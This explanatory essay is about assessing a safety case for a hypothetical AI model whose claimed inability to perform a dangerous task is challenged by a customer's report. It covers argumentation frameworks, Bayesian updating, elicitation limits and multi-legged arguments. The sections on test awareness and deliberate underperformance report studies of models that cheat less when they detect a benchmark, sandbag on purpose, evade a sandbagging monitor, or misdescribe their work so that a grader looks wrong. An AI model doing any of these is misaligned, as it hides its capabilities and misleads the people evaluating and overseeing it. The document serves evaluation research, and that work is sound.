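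The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) differs from Assurance 2.0 mainly in how far a defeat spreads. It calls this "a matter for expert judgement" and expects that engineers will more often restructure the argument. In one of its examples, a claim rests on three subclaims, which might concern the product, the process that produced it and evidence from the field. New evidence defeats one subclaim. The experts decide that the other two are enough, so the parent claim remains valid, although it and everything that relies on it are weaker. Under Assurance 2.0, the parent claim would be unsupported.

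An expert working on M's case in GSN could likewise decide that leg B is enough to keep the top claim valid. This flexibility is useful when the remaining support is independent of what failed. Here, both legs depend on the same elicitation, and the expert would have to notice this while working for a developer that wants to keep M on sale. The standard suggests recording the reasons for such a decision, so a reviewer could catch the mistake later. For a dangerous ability, the stricter default of Assurance 2.0 seems better, because blocking a claim unnecessarily leads to an investigation and perhaps a delay, while wrongly letting it stand means people go on relying on an argument that has failed.

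### Arguments that attack each other

Artificial intelligence researchers have studied conflicting arguments more abstractly. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, ignores the content of the arguments and represents a dispute as a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. A reasonable position is a set of arguments that do not attack one another and that together counter every attack on any of them.

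Several positions may meet this standard. The most cautious is the grounded extension. It starts with the arguments that nothing attacks. Each further step adds any argument that those already included defend by attacking all its attackers, until there are none left to add.

Dung's example has two arguments about Richard Nixon. One is that he was not a pacifist, because he was a Republican. The other is that he was a pacifist, because he was a Quaker. Each attacks the other, so a cautious reasoner has no unattacked argument to start from and accepts neither. A bolder reasoner may adopt any position that cannot be enlarged further, which Dung calls a preferred extension. Here each argument forms its own preferred extension, and nothing in the framework favours either. Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, express the same results by labelling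 each argument "in", "out" or "undecided". On the cautious reading, both arguments are undecided.

M's tests and the customer's report can conflict in the same way. The tests suggest that M cannot do the task and the report suggests that it can, so the cautious reading leaves both undecided. For leg A, this resembles the result under Assurance 2.0 when nobody has investigated the report.

The two approaches diverge once somebody points out that the customer has misreported results before. If nothing attacks that objection, Dung's method accepts it, rejects the report and reinstates the argument from the tests, as Pollock does in the example of Herbert and the swans, where Simon's word is enough to restore the original conclusion. Under Assurance 2.0, leg A would still be unsupported. Dung's method can also be stricter. If somebody attacks leg A with a vague doubt and nothing attacks the doubt,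 the method rejects leg A, whereas Assurance 2.0 only leaves it unsupported.

Dung's basic framework also does not represent the strength of an argument. The 300 failed attempts are one argument and the customer's report is another, and the result would be the same with 3 attempts or 3,000. Baroni and colleagues warn that treating such frameworks as sufficient on their own for formalising argument would be an oversimplification.

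Bloomfield and colleagues considered formal logics for reasoning with conflicting information but thought that safety cases pose a different problem. Those logics are for deciding what to conclude from contradictory premises. A developer is supposed to resolve contradictions in a safety case before relying on it, so the rules of Assurance 2.0 only need to mark which parts are still in dispute.

### Can any vague doubt veto a case?

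Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, anyone who can edit M's safety case can make the top claim unsupported by attaching a vague doubt to a claim. Graydon's far-fetched doubt about memory errors corrupting a test report would block the top claim as completely as the customer's report does.

Hafver and colleagues face the same objection, because under their rule any uncertain claim makes the top claim uncertain. In their example, a program that looks for cracks in images matches human experts who examine the same images. But experts might find more cracks by inspecting the structure in person, and this one open doubt leaves the top claim uncertain. Hafver and colleagues accept this result, arguing that nobody should accept an argument with remaining uncertainties and that the uncertainties show where to refine it. They have not yet tested their method on real cases.

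Bloomfield and colleagues reply that defeaters are transient, active only while people are developing or assessing a case. Somebody must eventually dismiss each one as unwarranted or investigate it. If the doubt turns out to be correct but minor, the developer may accept it. An unsupported top claim is then more a sign of unfinished work than a verdict that the system is unsafe. On this view, it does not matter much that trivial and serious doubts block the case equally, because they take very different amounts of work to clear. Somebody could dismiss the memory-error doubt by comparing the report with the original test logs, while the customer's report requires a proper investigation.

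This is a good answer for a case still in development. It is weaker for M, whose case was closed when the limited release began and was reopened when customers were already using the system. The rules set no deadline for investigating a doubt, and they do not determine whether M should stay available during the investigation.

The reply also shifts power from the critic to whoever may dismiss doubts. If M's developer alone decides which doubts are unwarranted, it could dismiss the customer's report as quickly as the memory-error one. The main protection is that the developer must give reasons, but this helps only if somebody else reads them. The software for Assurance 2.0 can keep refuted defeaters in the finished case as commentary, but it can also hide them. Bloomfield and colleagues report disagreement about whether evaluators should see them, and quote a colleague, Shankar, who holds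 that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". For a case like M's, the reviewer should see every doubt the developer has dismissed, along with the reasons, because dismissing a doubt is the easiest way to unblock the release.

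## Weighing one positive demonstration against many negative evaluations

The rules of Assurance 2.0 block leg A whether the customer is probably right or probably wrong. M's developer still has to judge which is more likely, because that affects how urgently it should investigate.

If the customer's success is genuine, M can do the task and leg A's claim is false, however many other attempts fail. The 300 failures don't prove that M can't do the task, because each attempt tested only one combination of prompt, tools and strategy. The developer also should not pool the results into a success rate of 1 in 301, because the customer used M under different conditions. With the customer's tools, M might succeed half the time or once in a thousand tries.

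### What 300 failures rule out

Failures can only put an upper limit on how often M succeeds. If n attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 failures in 300 attempts, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that M's success rate is below 1%, because a rate of 1% or higher would produce that result at most 5% of the time.

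At a success rate of 1%, 10,000 uses of M for this task would produce about 100 successes. Much lower rates can matter too. If M succeeded once in 10,000 tries on average, 300 attempts would all fail 97% of the time, yet 10,000 uses would have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. To bring the upper limit on M's success rate down to one in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 failures in a row.

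Older safety-critical industries have the same problem. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, point out that if all we know about a system is that it has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about 50%. Testing alone would take around 115,000 years to show that an airliner's software meets the required limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Regulators can certify airliners because engineers have other reasons to think the software has few or no critical faults. If the engineers are 95% confident of this before testing, n hours without failure make another 10n hours without failure likely.

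M's developer likewise needs to estimate, without using the 300 attempts, how likely it is that M can do the task. It might base this estimate on M's general coding ability or on the results of similar models. It can then judge how far each piece of evidence should move the estimate.

### Likelihood ratios

The usual tool for this is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is irrelevant. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend several related measures, including one that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed for codebreaking in the Second World War. Good's measure is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

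Good(C, E) = log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

Here C is the claim, E is the evidence, and P(E | C) is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true. A positive value supports the claim and a negative value counts against it. Taking logarithms lets an analyst add the weights of separate pieces of evidence instead of multiplying ratios.

Judging evidence by Good's measure has an advantage over asking experts how confident they are in the claim after seeing the evidence. They may have been about as confident beforehand, in which case the evidence contributed little. To use the measure, they must also estimate how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false, which people who want the claim to be true tend not to consider.

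Experts who dislike giving probabilities can use words instead. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a scale on which "neutral" stands for 0.5, "surprised" for 0.1 and "very surprised" for 0.01. An expert might be surprised to receive the customer's report even if M is capable, because few customers would attempt the task and tell the developer about it. The same expert might be very surprised to receive it if M is not capable, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.01, or 10.

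### How likely is it that M can do the task?

Suppose M's developer makes these assumptions:

- Before any testing, the probability that M is capable of the task is 0.2.
- If M is capable and the elicitation works, each attempt succeeds 2% of the time.
- The elicitation fails altogether with probability 0.1, whether or not M is capable. In that case every attempt fails.

If M is not capable, all 300 attempts are certain to fail. If M is capable, they all fail with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.98^300, which is about 0.102. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.102, so the test results are about a tenth as likely if M is capable as if it is not.

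To update the estimate, the developer converts the starting probability into odds (0.2/0.8 = 0.25) and multiplies by the likelihood ratio. This gives odds of 0.0255, or a probability of about 2.5%.

More tests of the same kind would barely lower the probability that M has the capability. The first 100 failures lower it from 20% to 5.2%, the next 200 lower it to 2.5%, and another 2,700 would lower it only to 2.4%. Almost all of the 0.102 is the chance that the elicitation failed. Repeating attempts with failed elicitation cannot reduce that chance, so no number of these tests can lower the odds that M has the capability by more than a factor of ten.

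The developer might judge that a report like the customer's had a 15% chance of arriving in the first three weeks if M is capable and a 0.5% chance if it is not, a likelihood ratio of 30. Multiplying the odds of 0.0255 by 30 gives odds of 0.77, or a probability of about 43%. A weaker report, only three times as likely if M is capable as if it is not, would raise the probability to about 7%.

| Evidence so far | Probability that M is capable | Probability that the elicitation failed |
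|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% |
| 300 failures | 2.5% | 12% |
| 300 failures and a weak report | 7% | 16% |
| 300 failures and a strong report | 43% | 48% |

The strong report changes the last column as much as the middle one. If M is capable, 300 failures most plausibly mean that the elicitation did not work. Evidence for the capability is therefore also evidence against the test methods that both legs share.

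If a developer instead assumed that its elicitation was perfect, the 300 failures would lower the probability that M is capable to 0.06%, and the strong report would raise it to only about 2%. The developer would then dismiss the customer as almost certainly mistaken, because it had ruled out imperfect elicitation, the most likely way for the customer to be right.

| Assumed chance that the elicitation failed | M is capable, after 300 failures | M is capable, after the strong report |
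|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06% | 2% |
| 2% | 0.6% | 14% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 43% |
| 30% | 7% | 69% |

The developer's starting estimate also matters. With a 10% chance of failed elicitation, the strong report would raise an estimate of 5% to about 14%, and one of 50% to 75%. The inputs are judgements, so a reviewer should ask to see the result for several plausible values.

Different tests help much more than repeating the same ones. Bloomfield and Rushby show that the most useful further evidence is whatever would still be surprising, given the evidence so far, if the claim were false. After 300 failures, another 300 with the same methods are about 99.95% certain, so the developer would learn almost nothing from them. Suppose a second team makes 300 attempts with its own methods, which also have a 10% chance of failing, independently of the first team's. If these attempts all fail too, the probability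 that M is capable falls to about 0.3%, and the strong report would then raise it to only 7%. In practice, the two teams probably share some blind spots, so the real gain would be smaller.

### How much better elicitation can find

The example treats elicitation as either working or failing completely, and complete failures do happen. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a cybersecurity quiz that limited each answer to five tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The service running GPT-5.4 rejected limits below 16, so it returned an error message for all 2,189 questions. The scoring program treated these messages as answers and reported an accuracy of 0.3%. When the limit was raised to 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

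A glance at the raw output would have exposed that mistake, but it is harder to notice that a model failed because it ran out of tokens. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular tested this by giving models 10 to 50 times the usual token budget on cyber tasks, and AISI published the results in March 2026 in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. The average run at the higher limit cost around $10, which a real attacker could easily afford.

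This offers a rough check on the 10% in M's example. Testers who stopped at 10 million tokens would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models. The 8% is a share of all the tasks, including any that no model solved, so these testers would have missed at least 8% of the solvable ones. The figure applies to M only if M's testers used a similarly tight token budget, but it suggests that a 10% chance of failed elicitation is not especially pessimistic.

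In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. They ran each task five times, with far larger compute budgets than usual. When a model's context window filled up, a summary replaced the earlier part of its work. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and in one condition they were told whether each answer was correct. Larger budgets substantially improved results on several of the benchmarks, and newer models usually scored higher at large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their methods simple, so tailoring them to a particular task might improve results further.

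The token budget used in an evaluation can greatly affect a safety decision. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later account of the same line of work, estimates that with 2.5 million tokens, the leading models have an 80% success rate on cyber tasks that take a skilled human about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they have the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. No model completed one of AISI's tests, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

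AISI advises evaluators to plot success against budget and check whether the curve is still rising where they stopped. If it is, the score is only a lower bound. This check does not help M's developer, because M's curve is flat at zero. M might never succeed, or the budget might have been too small for a first success, as it was for every model on the network attack below 30 million tokens. Recording how far M got in each attempt would help distinguish these possibilities. If M completed more steps whenever it had more tokens, 300 failures at a low budget would be weak evidence that it cannot do the task.

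The rule of three needs independent attempts, which makes testing less realistic because an attacker would learn from each failure. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, letting a model submit repeatedly improved results on all five benchmarks where the researchers analysed it. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark of complete cybersecurity tasks, feedback from earlier runs raised success by 5 to 7 percentage points when models retried tasks they had failed. Increasing the spending limit from $5 to $10 per task raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 11.0% to 19.2%.

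Safety training can also hide an ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 63% on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, or 90% if every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer counts as a success. The model's true score probably lies between the two, and OpenAI uses the higher figure as a cautious upper bound. M's developer should at least remove refusals from its count of failures. If M refused in 60 of the 300 attempts, only 240 tested its ability, and the rule of three gives a limit of 1.25% instead of 1%.

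A bigger budget does not always improve a model's results. *More compute, more capability* notes that on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), much larger budgets brought one model negligible improvement on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, even though it had hit its token limit in about 81% of its failed attempts. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose with spending, but that on BOTS v1, a benchmark of defensive security work, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with about a tenth of the tokens that the DeepSeek runs used. The developer therefore has to test whether a bigger budget would have changed M's results, rather than assume it would.

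### Models that recognise a test

More time and better tools may not help if a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour in response. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, looked for signs of this in GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning. According to the system card, Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's tests were not substantial evidence about how the model would behave elsewhere.

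A model can notice that it is being tested without acting on it, so Anthropic's researchers use tools that read a model's internal states to judge whether this awareness shaped a substantive choice. They judged that it had in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts from an automated audit, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. In the post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites these figures and objects that Anthropic reported neither the size nor the direction of the effect on behaviour. The objection is fair, because readers need both to correct the test results.

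One small experiment suggests that telling a model it is in a benchmark can greatly reduce cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying it was part of a benchmark. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

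Other evidence is less alarming. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's awareness of tests had increased significantly but had so far shown "only modest behavioral effects". The size of the effect may also depend on which kind of awareness researchers measure. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which ran eight experiments on 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify the kind measured.

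Most of these studies concern how models behave rather than what they can do, so they matter more for an argument that a model is trustworthy than for leg A. A model that cheats less when it detects a test looks better behaved than it is. Test awareness would undermine the evidence from the 300 failures only if M detected the test and then performed below its ability.

### Deliberate underperformance

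This is the sandbagging that reviewers of DeepMind's inability argument warned about. It breaks one of the assumptions in M's example, because only a capable model can hide a capability. The elicitation would then be more likely to fail if M is capable than if it is not. The first probability determines what the failures show about M's capability. If a capable M had a 30% chance of defeating the elicitation, the bottom row of the sensitivity table would apply, even if the elicitation always worked on incapable models.

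*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could tell which models were underperforming. One team trained five versions of an open model, Llama 3.3. Two of them did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as using double negatives, to confuse the investigators. A second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, but classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one of the two underperforming models and judged all three honest models to be underperforming.

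The investigators then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored the sandbagging models to full performance. This exposed the sandbagging model they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because the same training sometimes improved honest models too. Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging is easier to remove than to detect. They also warn that a model relying on a password may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms for reasons of its own.

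If the customer's session is genuine, it provides the correct example of the dangerous task needed for training on a demonstration. The developer could train a secured copy of M on it and repeat the tests on similar tasks. If the copy succeeded much more often, that would be a reason to distrust the original 300 failures, though the developer would have to consider whether the training had revealed the skill or taught it.

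When OpenAI told Astra, a leading model, to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitor read Astra's reasoning on the questions the model now got wrong, looking for signs of sandbagging. When the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught less than 11% of these cases, compared with nearly all of them for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra sandbagging if the model tried to.

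The two studies show that a lack of visible sandbagging is weak evidence that none took place. A developer that cites ordinary monitoring to justify a low estimate of the risk that elicitation failed should therefore have to show that the monitoring can catch a model that is trying to evade it. Neither study shows that a released model has hidden a dangerous ability of its own accord, because the models were trained to sandbag in one study and asked to in the other.

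### When the positive report is wrong

Positive results can mislead too. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on the broken quiz, which corresponds to six or seven "correct" answers, even though it had answered no questions. The scoring program had taken the letters A to D from the error messages as the model's answers.

A different model may also have produced the success. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that when Anthropic's safety system flagged a prompt to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's own apps automatically sent it to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. In Claude Code, one of those apps, the switch appeared only in a separate log entry, so evaluators who did not search the logs could credit one model with another's work. M's customer could make the same mistake if its software calls several models.

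Leaked answers are another risk. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but its training data may have included those flaws. OpenAI therefore also tested Astra on new benchmarks, including a version of ExploitBench dated June to August 2026.

Each of these possibilities makes the report more likely if M is not capable, which lowers the likelihood ratio. If M's developer found that the chance of a false report was 5% instead of 0.5%, the ratio would fall from 30 to 3, and the probability that M is capable would fall from 43% to about 7%. The chance of a false report also grows with the number of customers. If each had a one in 20,000 chance of sending a convincing but mistaken report, 1,000 customers would together have about a 5% chance of producing one.

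Evaluators can also dismiss a positive result too quickly. In the tests of Fable 5.2, peralice first skimmed the few cases that an automated grader had marked as cheating and took them for grader errors. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions, and that these descriptions had made the grader look wrong.

M's developer can separate the main explanations with specific checks:

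| Possible explanation | How to check it | What it means for leg A if true |
|---|---|---|
| The customer supplied the decisive step | Mark who contributed each step in the session log, then repeat the task without the customer's hints | The report loses most of its force, unless likely misusers could supply the same step |
| M had access to the answer | Search the training data and the files and web pages M could reach, then try a new task of the same kind | M may still be able to repeat known attacks |
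| Another model did the work | Match each response to the server's record of which model produced it | The report is not evidence about M |
| Somebody misjudged the result | Test M's output on a clean copy of the target | M did not complete the task, but may have come close |
| M was lucky | Repeat the task many times with the same prompts and tools | The claim is still false, because a rare success is a success |

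Checking for luck takes the most testing. If M succeeds in 2% of attempts with the customer's tools, there is an 82% chance that ten repetitions will all fail. Ten failures would therefore only lower the probability that M is capable from 43% to 38%. The developer would need about 150 repetitions to have a 95% chance of seeing a success. If all 150 failed, the probability that M is capable would drop to about 4%, provided that the customer's setup does bring out what M can do.

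## Combining argument legs that disagree

The dangerous task becomes a real threat only if M can do it and the safeguards fail to prevent M's misuse. The strong version of the customer's report raised the probability that M can do the task to 43%, so the remaining risk depends on leg B. Safety engineers have found that the value of a second leg in a multi-legged argument depends mostly on what it shares with the first.

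### Why a second leg should help

*On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) compares a two-legged argument to a redundant safety system. A plant might have two protection channels, one monitoring temperature and the other pressure, either of which can shut the plant down. This "1-out-of-2" system fails dangerously only if both channels fail. Similarly, if assessors accept a claim only when both legs support it, they will accept a false claim only if both legs are misleading. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station used a two-legged argument for the software in its protection system.

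Bloomfield and Littlewood separate two sources of doubt. Let *a* be the doubt that the evidence leaves even if a leg's assumptions are true, and *p* the chance that its assumptions are false. If assessors cautiously treat the claim as false whenever the assumptions are, the total doubt is at most

a(1 − p) + p

If *a* is the chance that a claim is false when a leg's assumptions hold, and *p* is the chance that those assumptions are false, the claim's total chance of being false is at most a(1 − p) + p. When *a* and *p* are both 10%, this limit is 19%. More evidence of the same kind reduces *a* but not *p*, so the limit can't fall below 10%. A second leg with different assumptions can lower it further. If *r* is the chance that both legs' assumptions are false, and two sound legs count for no more than one, the limit becomes a(1 − r) + r.

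| Chance that both legs' assumptions are false | Maximum doubt with two legs |
|---|---|
| 10% (they always fail together) | 19% |
| 5% | 14.5% |
| 1% (the chance if they fail independently) | 10.9% |

Bloomfield and Littlewood think the legs are unlikely to be independent. If engineers discover that their tests did not represent real use, they have reason to suspect that they misunderstood the system in other ways too, for instance when they wrote its specification. Even the members of a large and varied community can all make the same mistake. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite research showing that for more than a century physicists were overconfident about their measurements of physical constants.

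*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises the same concern about techniques for making AI systems behave as intended. Techniques that fail under the same conditions provide less protection together than techniques that fail independently. The paper recommends favouring research on techniques whose failures are uncorrelated with those of the leading ones, though its analysis is exploratory and covers only a sample of techniques.

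Evidence gathered for one leg can also refute another. Suppose one leg is a mathematical proof that a program contains no faults, and the other is a series of tests. A single failed test reduces confidence in the proof leg to zero, because it shows that the program has a fault. The testing leg may still hold because its claim is weaker. According to Bloomfield and Littlewood, 4,603 tests without a failure give 99% confidence that the program fails less than once in 1,000 uses. With one failure, 6,635 successful tests would support the same claim.

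Leg A resembles the proof because one confirmed success by M refutes it. Leg B, like the testing leg, could still hold, but only if its support does not depend on whatever went wrong in leg A.

### A model of testing and verification

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, examined this dependence with a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities in which arrows show which ones directly affect which others. Theirs has six variables:

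- **System:** the true probability that the system fails when called on.
- **Specification:** whether the description of what the system should do is correct.
- **Oracle:** whether the method of judging test results is correct.
- **Tests:** whether any test reveals a failure.
- **Verification:** whether a formal check finds that the system meets its specification.
- **Acceptance:** whether assessors accept the claim that the system fails less than once in 1,000 uses.

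The specification connects the testing and verification legs. If it is wrong, the system is more likely to be unreliable, and the oracle may well be wrong too. The test results depend on the system and the oracle, while the verification result depends on the system and the specification. Littlewood and Wright make two deliberately pessimistic assumptions: every test passes if the oracle is wrong, and any system passes verification if the specification is wrong.

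They then ask how much doubt remains if no test fails and verification succeeds. In their most favourable example, each leg alone leaves a doubt of about 12%, and the two together leave 4.5%. The second leg cuts the doubt to a little over a third, whereas multiplying the two doubts would give about 1.5%.

Even this gain depends on the generous assumption that the two legs tend not to fail together. Littlewood and Wright report a positive association between errors in the specification and in the oracle, but the probabilities they list make it negative. The oracle has a 62% chance of being wrong if the specification is right, and only a 29% chance if the specification is wrong. If the association is reversed and the overall chance of each error stays the same, the combined doubt is about 9%, so the second leg removes only about a quarter of the doubt.

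In another of their examples, the association really is positive, and combining the two legs also gives a modest gain. Verification alone leaves a doubt of 12%, testing alone leaves 7.4%, and both together leave 6.2%.

### How good news can lower confidence

With other inputs, a successful second leg makes things worse:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.01% |
| Successful verification only | 96.59% |
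| 10,006 tests without a failure only | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.71% |

Each leg raises confidence on its own. But adding successful verification to successful tests raises the doubt from 0.04% to 3.3%, almost ninety times as much. The network's probabilities show how this happens:

1. At the start, the assessor is more than 99.9% sure that the specification is right, and equally sure about the oracle. However, if the specification is wrong, the oracle almost certainly is too.
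2. All the tests succeed. With a working oracle, an unreliable system would almost certainly have failed at least one of them, so confidence in the system rises sharply. Doubt about the oracle also rises slightly, from 0.033% to 0.043%, because a broken oracle would have passed everything.
3. Verification succeeds. If the specification is right, only a perfect system has a realistic chance of passing, and the assessor initially thought that only about 1% of systems were perfect. If the specification is wrong, every system passes. The success is therefore about ninety times as probable if the specification is wrong, and doubt about the specification rises from 0.04% to 3.7%.
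4. If the specification is wrong, the oracle is probably wrong too, and an unreliable system would have passed both the tests and the verification. The assessor now has to allow a 3.7% chance that neither result is good evidence about the system.

Littlewood and Wright emphasise that the tests weaken the verification leg by casting doubt on the specification, but this effect appears small in their own figures. The tests raise doubt about the specification from 0.034% to 0.042%, and the successful verification accounts for nearly all of the rest.

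The same thing can happen with a single leg. In another example, 17,921 tests without a failure lower confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because a broken oracle becomes a plausible explanation for so many passes.

Littlewood and Wright concede that some of these inputs are probably not what real experts believe, and that their pessimistic assumptions may exaggerate the effect. They found no case where adding successful tests to successful verification lowered confidence, and they proved that this cannot happen if the claim is that the system is perfect. They leave open how often the problem arises in practice.

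This could plausibly happen with M. Suppose every attack on M's safeguards failed at the first step. The safeguards may be excellent, or the testers may have used much less than M's full ability in their attacks. The second explanation would also weaken leg A, so a perfect result for leg B might be a reason to re-examine both legs.

The comparison with redundant systems therefore has limits. In a 1-out-of-2 system, a second channel always improves reliability, but a second leg can reduce confidence in a claim even if that leg is convincing on its own. Assessors also can't calculate the combined confidence from the confidence in each leg alone, because they need to model how the legs depend on each other.

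### Model M's two legs together

In M's case, the connection is elicitation. Suppose the safeguards have a 95% chance of being adequate if the elicitation was sound, and a 50% chance if it failed. The developer can combine these figures with its earlier estimates of whether M is capable and whether the elicitation failed. After the strong report, the calculation is:

| Situation | Probability | Chance that the safeguards are inadequate | Probability of both |
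|---|---|---|---|
| M is capable and the elicitation failed | 42.5% | 50% | 21.2% |
| M is capable and the elicitation was sound | 0.9% | 5% | 0.04% |

The chance that M is capable and the safeguards are inadequate is therefore about 21%. If M is not capable, the safeguards are not needed for this task, so that case adds nothing to the total.

Almost all of the risk comes from the first row. If M is capable, there is a 98% chance that the elicitation failed, so the safeguards are least trustworthy when the developer needs them.

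A developer that overlooked this connection would multiply the 43% chance that M is capable by the 27% overall chance that the safeguards are inadequate. The result, 12%, is too low.

| Evidence so far | Chance that M is capable and the safeguards are inadequate | Result if the legs are treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 300 failures | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 300 failures and the weak report | 3.5% | 0.9% |
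| 300 failures and the strong report | 21% | 12% |

The developer could make a worse mistake by leaving leg B unchanged after the report, on the grounds that the customer never tested the full safeguards. The chance that the safeguards are inadequate would then stay at about 10%, and the combined estimate after the strong report would be only 4.5%. The 12% figure at least reflects that the report lowers confidence in the elicitation.

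Separate test methods would have made leg B much more useful. If a different team had tested the safeguards with its own elicitation, which also had a 10% chance of failing but independently of the first team's, the combined risk after the strong report would have been about 4%, roughly a fifth of the actual figure. The risk would have been somewhat higher if the teams shared blind spots.

The 50% figure is the least certain input, because it depends on how well the safeguards would hold against attacks that nobody tried. If the chance that the safeguards were inadequate, given failed elicitation, were only 20%, the combined risk would be 8.5%. At 80%, it would be 34%. The probability of actual harm also depends on whether anyone tries to misuse M, which these figures don't include.

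### Dempster's rule and strong conflict

The calculation for M needs a starting estimate of how likely M is to be capable. Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to ordinary probability, can combine evidence without one. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a review of twelve proposals for quantifying confidence in safety cases. Five of the proposals used this theory or something similar, and five others used Bayesian networks.

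In this theory, each source of evidence divides a total belief of 1 among the possible answers. It can also assign some belief to a set of answers, including the set of all of them, which amounts to "don't know". Dempster's rule then combines two sources:

1. Multiply each part of one source's belief by each part of the other's.
2. Assign each product to whatever the two parts have in common. "M is capable" and "don't know" together give "M is capable".
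3. Discard the products of parts that contradict each other.
4. Scale up what is left so that it adds up to 1.

Lotfi Zadeh, a critic of the rule, devised a famous example to show how it can fail. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour a 1% chance.

| | Doctor 2: concussion (0.99) | Doctor 2: tumour (0.01) |
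|---|---|---|
| **Doctor 1: meningitis (0.99)** | Contradiction: 0.9801 | Contradiction: 0.0099 |
| **Doctor 1: tumour (0.01)** | Contradiction: 0.0099 | Tumour: 0.0001 |

In the version of the calculation in *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025), the contradictions add up to 0.9999. The rule discards them and divides the remaining 0.0001 by itself, which gives a belief of 1 (certainty) that the patient has a tumour, even though both doctors thought a tumour very unlikely.

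A reasonable defence of the rule is that the absurd answer comes from the doctors' unjustified certainty. Doctor 1 gave concussion no chance, and Doctor 2 gave meningitis none. If both were entitled to rule those out completely, a tumour is the only possibility left. In *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule* (2013), Wilson thinks Glenn Shafer, who developed the theory from Arthur Dempster's work, answered Zadeh's criticisms convincingly in 1984. R Project's *Zadeh Example* reworks the problem and gets a probability of about 1% for a tumour and just under 50% for each of the other diagnoses.

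Real sources rarely justify such certainty, however, and the result does not show how much conflict the rule discarded. A common recommendation is to check the level of conflict before trusting the result. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects that no theory determines in advance how much conflict is too much. Low conflict does not guarantee a reliable result either. *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST benchmark problem* (2024) discusses an example in which a second doctor's opinion has no effect on the result, whether the conflict is high or low.

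The rule works well for M if the developer is honest about the limits of its tests. Suppose the tests support a belief of 0.9 that M is not capable, with 0.1 assigned to "don't know" because the elicitation may have failed, and the strong report supports a belief of 0.967 that M is capable, with 0.033 assigned to "don't know". The conflict is 0.87, and the rule gives a belief of about 75% that M is capable. Adding the developer's starting estimate of 20% as a third source lowers this to 43%, the same as the ordinary calculation.

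If the developer instead puts a belief of 1 on "M is not capable" and the report leaves any belief on "don't know", the rule returns complete certainty that M is not capable, however strong the report is. A conflict this large is a reason to suspect that the tests or the report is unreliable, but the rule discards the conflict.

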